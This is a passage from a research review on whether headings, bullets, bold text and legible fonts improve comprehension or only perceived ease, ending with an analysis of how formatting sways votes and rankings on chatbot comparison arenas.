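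Learners who already knew a lot about the subject gained more in retention than those who knew little or nothing, which is the opposite of what one would expect from expertise reversal. Knowledgeable learners may be better at turning a segment into a chunk during the pause. However, the result comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too.

The meta-analysis does not cover bulleted text, and its results may not apply to it. A narrated animation continues whether or not the learner has understood, and the learner can't look back at what it has already shown. Pauses give the learner time to catch up. Readers can already stop after any sentence and return to an earlier one, so bullets give them no more control than a paragraph does. Bullets can still mark where one idea ends and the next begins, which takes one bullet for each idea, however many there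 are.

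## What readers prefer and what helps them

People sometimes prefer the layout that helps them, but not always. Older adults preferred Morrow's medicine instructions as lists and also used the lists faster. Kools and colleagues' readers gave some higher ratings to extra headings, even though the headings saved them no time. The broadest evidence on how often people prefer the layout that helps them comes from tests of software and websites.

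### How often preference and performance agree

Nielsen and Levy (1994), in *Measuring usability*, collected 57 published papers and found that in about three-quarters of cases, people preferred the interface they performed best with. Chance would produce a match half the time, so preference was a useful but imperfect guide to performance.

Nielsen's *First Rule of Usability? Don't Listen to Users* (2001) gives the correlation as 0.44, based on 113 pairs of interfaces designed for the same task. Squaring that figure shows that one measure accounts for 19 per cent of the variation in the other. Nielsen later found a correlation of 0.53 for websites, or 28 per cent.

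Bailey (1993) had already argued that designers should treat preference and performance as separate goals and usually choose one, because they rarely have time to optimise both. He thought only a performance test could ensure that people would perform acceptably. Nielsen and Levy's results suggest that preference is a better guide to performance than Bailey implied, but his advice still makes sense for something like a medicine label, where choosing the wrong design one time in four would be dangerous.

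Nielsen and Levy had to work from published summaries, which often lacked statistical detail. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, asked for the raw data from 386 studies and obtained 73 usable sets. Satisfaction correlated at only 0.16 with how accurately or completely people did their tasks, and at 0.20 with how efficiently they did so. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 means someone with above-average accuracy has about a 55 per cent chance of being more satisfied than average.

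The link is weak but fairly consistent. Both correlations were positive in more than 80 per cent of the studies. In the studies that asked people which interface they preferred, people made errors about 13 per cent of the time with the one they preferred and 18 per cent with the alternative.

### Why the estimates differ

Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found stronger links in data from 90 usability tests of products such as printers, websites and accounting software. The correlation between completing a task and satisfaction ratings given straight after it was 0.51, averaged over several methods of calculation. Ratings given at the end of the whole test were much less closely related to performance. The table compares the two kinds of rating using each person's average results, the only method available for both.

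| Correlation of satisfaction with | Rated after each task | Rated after the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Working quickly | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Avoiding errors | 0.45 | 0.16 |

The two columns come from partly different sets of tests, but the gap makes sense. After a task, researchers typically ask people whether they were satisfied with the time it took. At the end of the session, they may ask whether people would like to use the system frequently, and the answer also depends on past experience and opinions of the brand. The last task may also influence that answer more than the earlier ones. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective* (2000) similarly warns that ratings given after using a system may capture a lasting impression without predicting performance well.

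This explains part of the disagreement with Hornbæk and Law, whose studies mostly measured satisfaction once or twice per person. Those studies also covered a wider variety of tasks, from clicking on targets to writing essays, while Sauro and Lewis's tasks were mostly routine office tasks with a clear end.

The correlation also depends on whether researchers analyze individual attempts or averages. Sauro and Lewis found a correlation of 0.42 between satisfaction and task completion when they treated each attempt at a task as a separate observation, and 0.68 when they first averaged the results for each task. One person's rating depends partly on their mood and how generously they score. Averaging over many people cancels out much of this variation and leaves the differences between tasks.

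Many people's preferences together can be a better guide than any one person's, because averaging removes the quirks that differ from person to person. But it removes only those quirks. If most people like a bold heading for the same mistaken reason, asking a thousand more will make the average more precise but no more accurate.

### Failures that people don't notice

People can only mark a design down for a failure if they notice it. Hornbæk and Law separate errors that people make along the way, such as opening the wrong menu, from errors in the final result. Errors along the way had a correlation of 0.44 with how slowly people worked, compared with 0.16 for errors in the result. Someone who opens the wrong menu has to go back, which takes time and is annoying. Sauro and Lewis point out that people are often unaware of errors in the result, which would weaken any link between those errors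 and satisfaction.

Misunderstanding a text is usually an error in the result. A reader who wrongly concludes from a leaflet that they can take two tablets at once doesn't get stuck or lose any time. People also don't seem to be good at judging their results when asked directly. In six of Hornbæk and Law's studies, the average correlation between people's assessment of their own success and their actual success was 0.22, which was not reliably different from zero.

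In *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, Sauro examined 19,576 task attempts, 29 per cent of which failed. People gave the highest possible ease rating to 14 per cent of the tasks they failed and 27 per cent of those they completed. Sauro thinks one major reason people rated failed tasks so highly is that they didn't know they had failed.

In his figures, bad ratings are also more informative than good ones. Before their rating is known, the chance that a person completed the task is 71 per cent. It rises only to 83 per cent if they gave the design the highest rating, but falls to 22 per cent if they gave it the lowest. Someone who hates a design has probably run into a real problem, but people can also run into one without noticing and still love the design.

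### Preferred fonts and fast fonts

Comparing fonts is a cleaner test of preference than comparing most layouts, because changing the font leaves the words and argument the same. *Towards Individuated Reading Experiences* (Wallace, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2022) compared 16 common fonts using hundreds of paid participants, aged 18 to 71, who read short passages on their own devices.

The researchers first adjusted the fonts for size, because two fonts set at the same nominal size can look quite different, and a reanalysis of their earlier study had shown that people's preferences depended partly on how big a font looked. For each of the other 15 fonts, they calculated three sizes: one matching 16-pixel Times in the height of a lower-case x, one in average letter height and one in average letter width. They then used people's judgements of size to choose each font's size for the main study.

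People read 35 per cent faster in their fastest font than in their slowest, with no loss of comprehension. No font was best for everybody, and people's preferences did not predict their reading speed, even after adjusting for font size. *Best Font for Online Reading*, an article about the research, reports an average of 314 words a minute in people's fastest font and 275 in their favourite, a difference of about 27 seconds over 1,000 words.

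Readability Matters' *Can we Accelerate Adult Reading?* describes related research by Wallace and colleagues on 386 adults. In that research, 80 per cent believed that their preferred font would be their best, but it was for only 18 per cent. Another Readability Matters paper gives similar figures of 77 and 20 per cent. In the font article's study, each person read in five fonts. If the same was true of the other two studies, picking a font at random would also have been right 20 per cent of the time.

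The size of the benefit is less certain than the finding that preference doesn't predict it. A person's reading speed varies from one passage to the next, so one of five fonts will be fastest even if fonts make no difference. If speeds varied purely by chance, with a standard deviation of 34 words a minute, the fastest of five readings would on average be about 39 words a minute faster than a randomly chosen one, which matches the gap between 314 and 275. It would be about a third faster than the slowest, close to the reported 35 per cent.

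Real differences between fonts would produce the same pattern, so this calculation doesn't show that the differences are illusory. An experimenter could test whether they are real by having people read new passages in the same fonts and checking whether each person's fastest font was still the fastest. Either way, the favourite did no better than an average font. Someone who enjoys a font may still have a good reason to use it, because 275 words a minute is not slow and enjoyment may keep them reading.

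### Realistic displays

In a 1995 article, *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them*, the psychologists Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens discussed cases in which people preferred a display that made them perform worse. Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John later named a common version of this problem *naive realism*. People tend to prefer realistic displays, such as three-dimensional scenes, and expect them to work better, even for tasks they do better with plainer displays.

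A hiker planning a route might prefer a photograph of a mountain to a contour map. The photograph looks more like the mountain, but it hides the far side of each ridge and makes distances hard to judge. The map shows little except what the hiker needs to measure.

Smallman and St. John's explanation is that people overestimate how much they take in when they look at a scene. Seeing feels effortless and complete, so they expect a display that resembles the world to be informative. Headings and bullets don't resemble the world, so this explanation doesn't apply to them directly. But people can still misjudge what helps them in a predictable direction, and averaging many people's judgments wouldn't correct that kind of error.

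### Court judgments with an AI guide

In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured comprehension and people's opinions in the same experiment. JudgmentLens is a program that helps people without legal training read court judgments. It adds an AI-written summary, a timeline, a diagram linking the evidence to the ruling, a table showing which evidence the court accepted, and a chatbot that answers questions, all with links to the relevant passages of the judgment. The program adds a good deal of explanation as well as structure. The researchers had checked its material for the cases in the experiment by hand.

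Sixteen people in China each read two theft judgments of about 14 pages each, one as an ordinary PDF and the other in JudgmentLens. The researchers varied the order and which judgment went with which format. For each case, people answered five questions on matters such as the outcome, the disputed issues and the evidence, with the document in front of them. They then rated their understanding and how demanding the task was.

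| | PDF | JudgmentLens | Difference (95% confidence interval) | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 | 1.06 (−0.11 to 2.24) | 0.56 |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 | 1.50 (0.70 to 2.30) | 1.70 |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 2.96 | −1.65 (−2.27 to −1.03) | −1.58 |
| Time (minutes) | 14.69 | 10.44 | −4.25 (−7.62 to −0.88) | −0.94 |

The last column is calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Chen and colleagues report. Their own effect sizes, which are based on how much each person's results changed, are 0.48 for comprehension and 1.00 for self-reported understanding. By either method, self-reported understanding improved two to three times as much as comprehension scores.

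The experiment was too small to show whether JudgmentLens improved comprehension or only felt helpful. The measured effect of 0.56 on comprehension would be a substantial benefit if it were real, and the interval runs from a tiny loss to a gain of more than two points. The experiment would have needed about 36 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that large. Many people also scored close to full marks, which left little room for improvement.

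The experiment shows how easily a small study can produce a clear result about opinions and an unclear one about comprehension. If Chen and colleagues had only asked their 16 readers how well they understood, they would have had strong evidence of success. The readers may also have been generous to a new program that the researchers had built. Nielsen notes that people tend to bend their answers towards what they think the questioner wants to hear. Méndez and Such's much larger study of privacy policies is better evidence of a real gap between opinion and understanding. In that study, the formats that seemed clearer hardly changed accuracy.

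People's preferences also depended on what they were choosing for. After participants had a further session with a PDF and a separate chatbot, Chen and colleagues asked them to rank the three ways of reading. Nobody chose the plain PDF as their overall favourite, but five of the 16 ranked it first as the one they would trust for an important decision.

### Before use, after use and after feedback

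Preferences are least reliable when people haven't yet used what they are judging. Nielsen warns designers against showing people several designs and asking which they like, because people then comment on surface features. A spinning logo looks good to someone who isn't trying to do anything on the page. *Performance vs preference*, by the consultancy Research Collective, describes a test of two versions of a report that used charts to explain scores. Everyone preferred the more attractive version, but no one could correctly explain what it showed.

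Using a design gives people better grounds for an opinion, but they may still not know how well they did. Someone comparing the two sets of instructions for bleeding a radiator might at first choose the bulleted version because it looks quick to follow. After doing the job, they know whether they lost their place or spilled water, and might change their mind. But if they misread the gauge and left the pressure too low, they won't find out until the boiler stops working.

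Even when people judge their own experience accurately, their opinions may be a poor basis for choosing a design that everyone has to use. *Why we care more about effectiveness than efficiency or satisfaction* (2017), a post on a UK government blog, describes online date fields that don't move people automatically from one box to the next. Some people grumble about this in tests, but they still fill in the boxes quickly. The designers left out automatic movement because they knew of no version that worked for everybody, and they cared more about the few people it might stop from using a service than about the many who would like it.

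People who vote between two chatbot answers have usually read both, but often haven't acted on either or learned whether it was correct. Someone who asked for a poem has used it by reading it, and someone who asked for a short program can run it before voting. But someone who asked why their radiator was cold may have to judge by how the answers look and whether they feel they understood them. Text that is easy to read can make people feel they understood it whether or not they did.

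## Text that feels easy: judgements of truth, quality and learning

*Processing fluency* is how easy something feels to take in. A text can feel easy because its argument is clear, because the reader already knows the subject, or because the print is large and dark. People often can't tell where the ease comes from, so they may attribute it to the content when the print caused it.

Legible print makes people expect to remember more, usually without improving their memory. It has a tiny effect, if any, on whether they believe a statement. Most of the experiments varied fonts, colours or words, so applying their results to headings and bullets requires some guesswork.

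### How ease becomes a judgement

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, explains why people base judgements on ease. Familiar claims are easier to process than new ones, and a coherent story is easier to follow than a contradictory one, so someone without the time or motivation to check a claim can use ease as a rough sign that it is true. Ease can mislead when it depends on something irrelevant, such as the font. In one experiment, people who read instructions for an exercise routine in a hard-to-read font expected the exercise itself to be harder.

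What people infer from ease also depends on the question they are answering. People asked whether they have seen a word before take ease as a sign that they have, while people asked how long the word was on the screen take the same ease as a sign that it was there for longer.

People stop relying on how easy a text feels to read when they realise that the source of the feeling is irrelevant, for instance when they notice that the text is hard to read only because of its font. They also respond more to changes in ease than to a constant level, so a clear text may make a stronger impression beside an unclear one than by itself.

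Ease may also make people less careful. Schwarz describes an experiment in which people had to say how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They knew that some questions might have no correct answer, and most people know that the ark was Noah's. Even so, 88 per cent of those who read the question in a clear black font answered "two", compared with 52 per cent of those who read it in a grey script.

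Awkward fonts don't reliably make people think harder. If they did, a clean layout might make readers less likely to spot a chatbot's mistake. *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) describes an earlier meta-analysis by Meyer and colleagues of 17 studies that used misleading puzzles, such as the one about the bat and the ball. People solved the puzzles no more often when the font was hard to read (*d* = −0.01).

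### Legible statements and truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to believe a statement when it is easy to read. They had 229 students judge the truth of 32 statements that many people can't confirm from memory, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out clearly against the white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

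The effect size was only about 0.13, which would move the average student in a class of 100 from 50th place to about 45th. Repeating a statement has a much larger effect, at 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis, and researchers have tested it far more often. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies of repetition with a total of 31,184 participants.

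Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) compared legibility and repetition directly in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*. In their second experiment, 102 people first read a set of trivia statements. They then saw more statements, half of which repeated earlier ones in different words, in high or low contrast. Each statement stayed on screen for five seconds, and people learned only afterwards whether to rate how true it was or how pretty it looked.

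| | Truth (1 to 6) | Looks (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| High contrast | 4.32 | 4.10 |
| Low contrast | 4.08 | 2.82 |
| Repeated content | 4.61 | 3.54 |
| New content | 3.79 | 3.38 |

Contrast changed ratings of looks by 1.28 points but ratings of truth by only 0.24. Repetition changed ratings of truth by 0.82 and ratings of looks by only 0.16. In an earlier experiment with 264 people, contrast similarly added 1.00 to ratings of looks and 0.10 to ratings of truth. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people can distinguish between different kinds of ease and use whichever seems relevant to the question.

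The change in contrast may have made the statements only slightly easier to process, and repetition much easier. The large effect on looks doesn't rule this out, because people may find strong contrast attractive in itself. Even so, the results suggest that a reader can be impressed by how a text looks without believing it much more.

The effect of contrast on judgements of truth may be weaker still. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) describes two online studies that checked an earlier report that statements seem truer when clear print unexpectedly follows faint print. Neither the contrast nor the unexpected change affected judgements of truth, although people read the high-contrast statements faster. Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published studies and concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers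 had thought.

People also seem to learn the link between ease and truth. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach argues that people trust ease because it usually goes with truth. After he trained people on statements where the clearly visible ones were false and the faint ones true, they judged repeated statements as less likely to be true than new ones. By the same logic, someone who keeps finding errors in neatly formatted answers might come to distrust neat formatting.

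Judging by the size of the two effects, repetition may do more than legibility to make a chatbot's claims believable. If a chatbot states a conclusion in a heading, puts it in bold in the paragraph below and repeats it in a summary, seeing the claim three times would probably sway readers more than the bold type would.

### Long words and clever authors

People judge writers, as well as statements, by how easy the text feels to read. Of 110 Stanford students, 86.4 per cent admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) tested whether this works.

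In the first of Oppenheimer's five experiments, 71 students each read an excerpt from an application to graduate school and decided whether to admit the writer. He combined each decision with the student's confidence in it to give a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67. Versions in which he had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a thesaurus averaged −2.1.

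Swapping words automatically can produce clumsy sentences, and readers may have been objecting to those. Oppenheimer therefore compared two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, and then replaced the long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones. In the fourth experiment he changed only the font, and in the fifth he printed an essay on a printer that was low on toner. The table shows readers' ratings of the author's intelligence.

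| | Readers | Easier version (1 to 7) | Harder version (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes, without his name | about 20 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Dissertation abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Essay in a clear or awkward font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Essay with normal or low toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Low toner reversed the pattern. Oppenheimer suggests that readers recognised the printer as the cause of their difficulty, tried not to hold it against the writer and overcorrected. But this explanation fits poorly with his font experiment, in which he printed the instructions in the same font as the text so that readers would attribute the font to him rather than to the writer. The few readers he interviewed did so, yet readers still rated the writer as less intelligent. It is therefore hard to predict whether readers would make allowances for headings or bullets, which they can also easily see.

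The individual results are weak. The effect size for the font was 0.48, and by the usual two-sided test, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. Oppenheimer reports the overall result of the first experiment as statistically significant, but his figures imply a probability of about 9 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent limit. But the results of the first four experiments are all in the same direction, so they are more convincing together than separately.

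Three of those four changed the wording, so they support plain vocabulary more than any kind of layout. Oppenheimer also advises only against needless complexity. A long word may be the most precise one available, and experts find the jargon of their own field easy to read.

### Predicting what you will remember

Ease can also mislead readers when they predict how much they will remember. Psychologists call this prediction a *judgement of learning*. In 2008 Rhodes and Castel had people study words in large or small type and predict which ones they would recall. People expected to remember more of the large words, but they recalled about the same number of each.

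Speech can have a similar effect. Xie and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which people watched a video of a speaker explaining a scientific idea either fluently or haltingly, then predicted how much they would remember ten minutes later. Those who watched the halting speaker expected to remember less, but recall did not differ between the groups. This suggests that the speaker's manner affected people's confidence much more than their learning. With only 42 people, however, the margin of error on an effect size would be about 0.6 either way, so the experiment doesn't show that the two performances taught equally well.

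If students generally expect to remember more than they do, a halting speaker may make their predictions more accurate by lowering them. The practical danger comes from fluent speakers, because students who think they have already learned something have less reason to review it.

Headings seem to work differently from large type. In Prinz-Weiß and König's experiment, headings raised students' scores more than they raised students' predictions of those scores. This may be because a heading can give readers information about the text below it, whereas larger type adds none.

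### Do hard-to-read fonts help people learn?

If easy print gives readers false confidence, harder print might make them work harder and learn more. In 2011, Diemand-Yauman and colleagues reported that people remembered more from material in hard-to-read fonts, first in a laboratory experiment with 27 people and then in classrooms with 222 students. The finding attracted a lot of interest because changing a font costs a school almost nothing.

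An awkward font could plausibly help people learn, since some difficulties do improve memory. For example, people remember a word better when they have had to fill in its missing letters. According to *disfluency theory*, an awkward font makes a task feel difficult, which prompts people to think more carefully. But working memory is limited, which leads to the opposite prediction. Recognising letters in an awkward font uses up some of the reader's capacity and leaves less for the subject, without giving the reader anything useful to do.

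Later experiments had mixed results. French and colleagues gave 275 students facts about a fictional star. About 35 minutes later, those who had read them in Monotype Corsiva, a font that imitates handwriting, remembered more than those who had read them in Arial. Miele and Molden had 114 people read about the effects of television news, and those who read the text in Juice ITC, an italic font that Oppenheimer had also used, remembered less. Most other experiments found no difference, including several that reused material from the original study.

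Xie and colleagues combined 25 articles on learning from written or spoken texts, including some unpublished work. They compared material that was hard to read or hear with the same material in an easier form.

| | Effect of the harder version (*d*) | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −0.01 | 3,135 |
| Transfer to new problems | 0.03 | 939 |
| Predicted learning | −0.43 | 901 |
| Learning time | 0.52 | 689 |

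Harder material had no overall effect on recall or transfer, but it lowered people's predictions of their own scores and made them take longer. In a class of 100 ranked from highest to lowest, the average student would move from 50th to about 67th for confidence and to about 30th for time spent. Xie and colleagues tested whether harder material improved recall in particular circumstances, such as when people knew a test was coming or already knew something about the subject, but none reliably made a difference.

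The average effect could be zero because two effects cancel out. An awkward font might interfere with reading, while the extra time readers spend makes up for it. Either way, people who take longer to remember the same amount have learned less per minute, so writers have no reason to make their texts hard to read. But the result is not evidence that people learn more from a text just because its print is easier to read.

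### From print to layout

Applying this research to headings and bullets assumes that layout makes a text feel easier and that readers then attribute that ease to the content. The first assumption is likely to be true, since the participants in Méndez and Such's study found every redesigned privacy policy clearer than the official page. The experiments on print only weakly support the second, because contrast barely affects belief. Some of the ease may also come from layout that helps readers understand, as when an accurate heading prepares them for the paragraph below it.

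An experimenter could test the second step by presenting the same true and false claims in paragraphs and in bullets, then asking people which are true. If bullets produced an illusion, people would accept more of both the false and the true claims. But if the effect were as small as Reber and Schwarz's, and each person saw only one layout, the experiment would need about 930 people per layout for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

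Two studies are more relevant to layout than the research on fonts is. In *Truthiness and information graphics*, Larson and Cheng gave some readers contents pages with well-designed information graphics, and those readers rated the content as more interesting, more clearly written and more scientifically rigorous. Larson and Cheng conclude that good design changes how people process information, but ratings can't show that, because readers may rate a page higher without processing it any differently. The graphics could also have raised the ratings by adding information. The short summary of the project doesn't give the size of the effect or the number of readers. This is still the most direct sign here that good design can make work seem more rigorous.

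Janssen and Jansen (2018) tested numbered arguments in *Persuasion by numbers*. They asked 265 people in the Netherlands to imagine that they had claimed for a stolen laptop and to read a letter in which the insurer gave four reasons for refusing to pay. Some people got strong reasons, such as that the policy didn't cover thefts outside the EU, and others got weak ones, such as that the customer had already made three claims that year.

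Janssen and Jansen also varied whether the letter announced "four reasons" and whether it introduced each one with a phrase such as "the second reason is". Letters that did both were about a third of a point more persuasive than the rest on a seven-point scale, after allowing for what people remembered and how they rated the text and the writer's empathy. When a letter used only one of the two devices, people rated the text lower, which in turn made it less persuasive.

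This could be because the letter looked well organised. Janssen and Jansen think the numbering also helped people examine the reasons more closely. With full numbering, people rated the writer's likeability at 4.8 out of 7 when the reasons were strong and 3.8 when they were weak. In the other letters, the average was 3.9 whether the reasons were strong or weak. If the numbering had only made the letter look good, it should have raised the ratings for weak reasons too.

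However, that pattern appeared only for likeability, one of six outcomes, and not for persuasiveness. The numbers were words in an ordinary paragraph, so the experiment provides little evidence about vertical lists. In the Radboud thesis on deleting emails, vertical lists did not make the arguments more persuasive.

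## What arena voters reward: 137,000 French votes

On the French arena Compar:IA, answers with more bold text win more votes, even after controlling for length and model. The advantage is small, and the votes alone can't show whether people liked the bold text or something that tends to come with it.

Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 votes on conversations in French, leaving out ties. If a conversation continued after the vote, they measured only the text the voter had already seen. According to *compar:IA*, the platform collects no information about voters' age, education or occupation, although schools and universities use it widely. The data don't identify individual users either, so one person may have cast many of the votes, and the margins of error are probably somewhat too narrow.

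### Separating the formatting from the model

Simply counting how often the answer with more bold wins would be misleading, because each model has its own formatting habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ChatGPT tends to use headings and to bold the key points of numbered lists, while Claude uses plainer lists. If the model that uses more bold is also more accurate, it will win more votes, and the bold will seem to be the reason.

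Zilinskas and colleagues therefore started from a *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings, and added the differences in presentation between the two answers. With only two features, their formula would be:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂)

- P(A wins) is the probability that the voter chooses answer A over answer B.
- β_A and β_B are the strengths of the models that wrote the two answers. A model has the same strength in every contest.
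- Δ₁ is the difference between the answers in one feature, such as the number of bold phrases in A minus the number in B. Δ₂ is the difference in another, such as the number of headings. The researchers divide each difference by its standard deviation across all the votes.
- γ₁ and γ₂ are the weights of those features. A weight is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to win.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50 per cent.

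The researchers find the strengths and weights that best fit the votes, using who won each contest and what the answers looked like.

An advantage of one standard deviation in a feature multiplies the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by e^γ. In the version of the model with the most features, this multiplier is 1.11 for bold. With that advantage in an otherwise even contest, the chance of winning goes from 50 per cent to about 52.6 per cent (1.11/2.11).

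For a rough sense of scale, ChatGPT's answers to US adults averaged about 11 bold phrases in *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (Xue, Oh and colleagues, 2025). If one standard deviation on Compar:IA were ten phrases, an answer would need ten more bold phrases than its rival to gain those 2.6 percentage points.

### Bold, headings and lists

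The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when a feature increases by one standard deviation. The first column covers each feature on its own, the second includes all five together, and the third adds the answer's length and several measures of its language.

| | One feature at a time | All five features | Length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
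| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The 1.7 per cent for lists and the 0.8 per cent for code blocks are not statistically significant. With its margin of error, the figure for bold in the last column ranges from 8.8 to 13.6 per cent.

Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with headings usually has bold phrases too, so an estimate that accounts only for headings also picks up the effect of bold. The last column covers fewer votes (127,092) because some answers lacked a language measure. The missing votes don't explain why the estimate for bold falls to 11.0 per cent, since it was 20.4 per cent on those same 127,092 votes when only the five formatting features were included.

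None of the columns gives the effect of adding bold to a finished answer. The first is probably too high, and the last could be too high or too low, partly because adjusting for length can also remove the effect of real quality. Length itself raised the odds by 8.3 per cent.

Voters responded to more than what they could see at a glance. A more varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within short stretches of text, raised an answer's odds of winning by 16.8 per cent, more than bold did. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this measure may partly reflect how specific an answer is. Even with all these features, the statistical model identified the winner only 64.2 per cent of the time, so votes depend mostly on factors it didn't include.

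The formula also multiplies the odds by the same amount for every extra bold phrase, so it can't show whether voters, like the readers in the Lorches' experiments, stop benefiting from bold when there is too much of it.

### Votes after one question and after several

About 11 per cent of the votes came after the voter had asked at least one follow-up question. Bold and headings mattered much less in those conversations, as shown by these figures from the model that includes length and language.

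| | One question | Several questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| Headings | 8.6% | 3.5% |
| Length | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 16.2% | 13.7% |

If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one standard deviation more bold text would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50 to 53.7 per cent after one question, but only to 50.8 per cent after several. Of the four declines, only those for bold and headings are statistically significant.

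Layout may matter most when voters have little else to judge by. After several questions, they have also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But people choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or care more about the answers.

The way the researchers counted may also explain part of the decline. They added up the bold phrases in all of a model's answers before the vote, and ten extra phrases are less noticeable spread over four answers than in one. Vocabulary variety is a proportion, so it doesn't add up across answers, which would fit its smaller decline.

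### Advice, summaries and translations

Zilinskas and colleagues also sorted the opening questions by task, using French keywords. They didn't check how accurately this worked, and about a third of the questions fitted no category, so the results are only suggestive. They also didn't adjust these results for length, so the figures for bold should be compared with the 19.0 per cent above.

Bold was most strongly associated with winning when people asked for advice (38.9 per cent) or a summary (34.7 per cent), and less strongly when they asked for code, explanations, ideas or writing. The estimate for translations was negative (−11.8 per cent), though this could be due to chance. A negative result would make sense, since someone copying a translated letter has no use for bold phrases in it. Lists were clearly associated with winning only when people asked for explanations (14.4 per cent).

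When the researchers sorted the votes by subject instead, the estimate for bold was positive in all 14 subjects, from 15.0 per cent for education to 63.7 per cent for politics and government. The estimates for subjects with fewer votes have wide margins of error, so the order of the subjects may mean little.

### Adjusted rankings and tests of ability

Arenas use the same method to adjust their rankings. This adjustment, called *style control*, ranks models by their strengths (β) after using the weights (γ) to account for presentation. Compar:IA applies it by default. On 27 July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

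Someone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model might conclude that style control had removed a bias. For independent evidence, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven *benchmarks*, standard tests of ability in areas such as science, mathematics and programming. If formatting wins votes without reflecting ability, a ranking adjusted for formatting should agree better with the benchmarks.

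Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though each difference could be due to chance. On the broadest comparison, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation across 38 models was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.70 after adjusting for formatting. Adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64.

This is weak evidence that the adjustment makes rankings worse. The seven comparisons overlap, and the broadest one leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the two models that moved most on the live ranking. A model that solves hard mathematics problems may be no better at explaining why a radiator is cold. But the comparisons do not support the claim that an adjusted ranking measures ability better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings so people can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

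### Two other arenas

Style control began on Chatbot Arena, an English-language site later known as LMArena. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, described the method and its first results in *Does style matter?* (2024). When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from sixth place to 11th. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* had said that lists and line breaks made the model's style distinctive, but also that a rival, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused too many requests. Voters may have been reacting to the refusals as well as to the style. LMArena later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

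The most recent estimates come from a much smaller arena. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI systems each train a language model, then asked people at an AI conference and online to compare the results. They did this twice, and their estimates use 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second. The table gives the weights (γ) for both arenas.

| | LMArena | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
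|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

In all three arenas, longer and more formatted answers tended to win, but the kind of formatting that mattered differed. Bold had the largest weight of any formatting feature on Compar:IA and the smallest on LMArena. On RSI Arena, it had a clear positive weight in the first round and none in the second, though with so few votes, that change may be due to chance. When features occur together, small differences in the data can also shift weight from one to another. For example, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when LMSYS left out length.

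The weights can't be compared directly with those from Compar:IA, because the analyses use different scales for differences in formatting. For Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues subtract one answer's count from the other's. LMSYS and Huang and colleagues also subtract, but then divide the difference by the total for both answers. If one pair of answers has 12 and 8 bold phrases and another has 3 and 2, the French method gives differences of 4 and 1, while the other gives 0.2 for both pairs (4/20 and 1/5).

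Each group also divides by the standard deviation in its own votes, so "one standard deviation" is a different amount of bold on each arena. Unlike the others, the French model includes vocabulary and sentence structure, and this changes its estimate of the effect of formatting.

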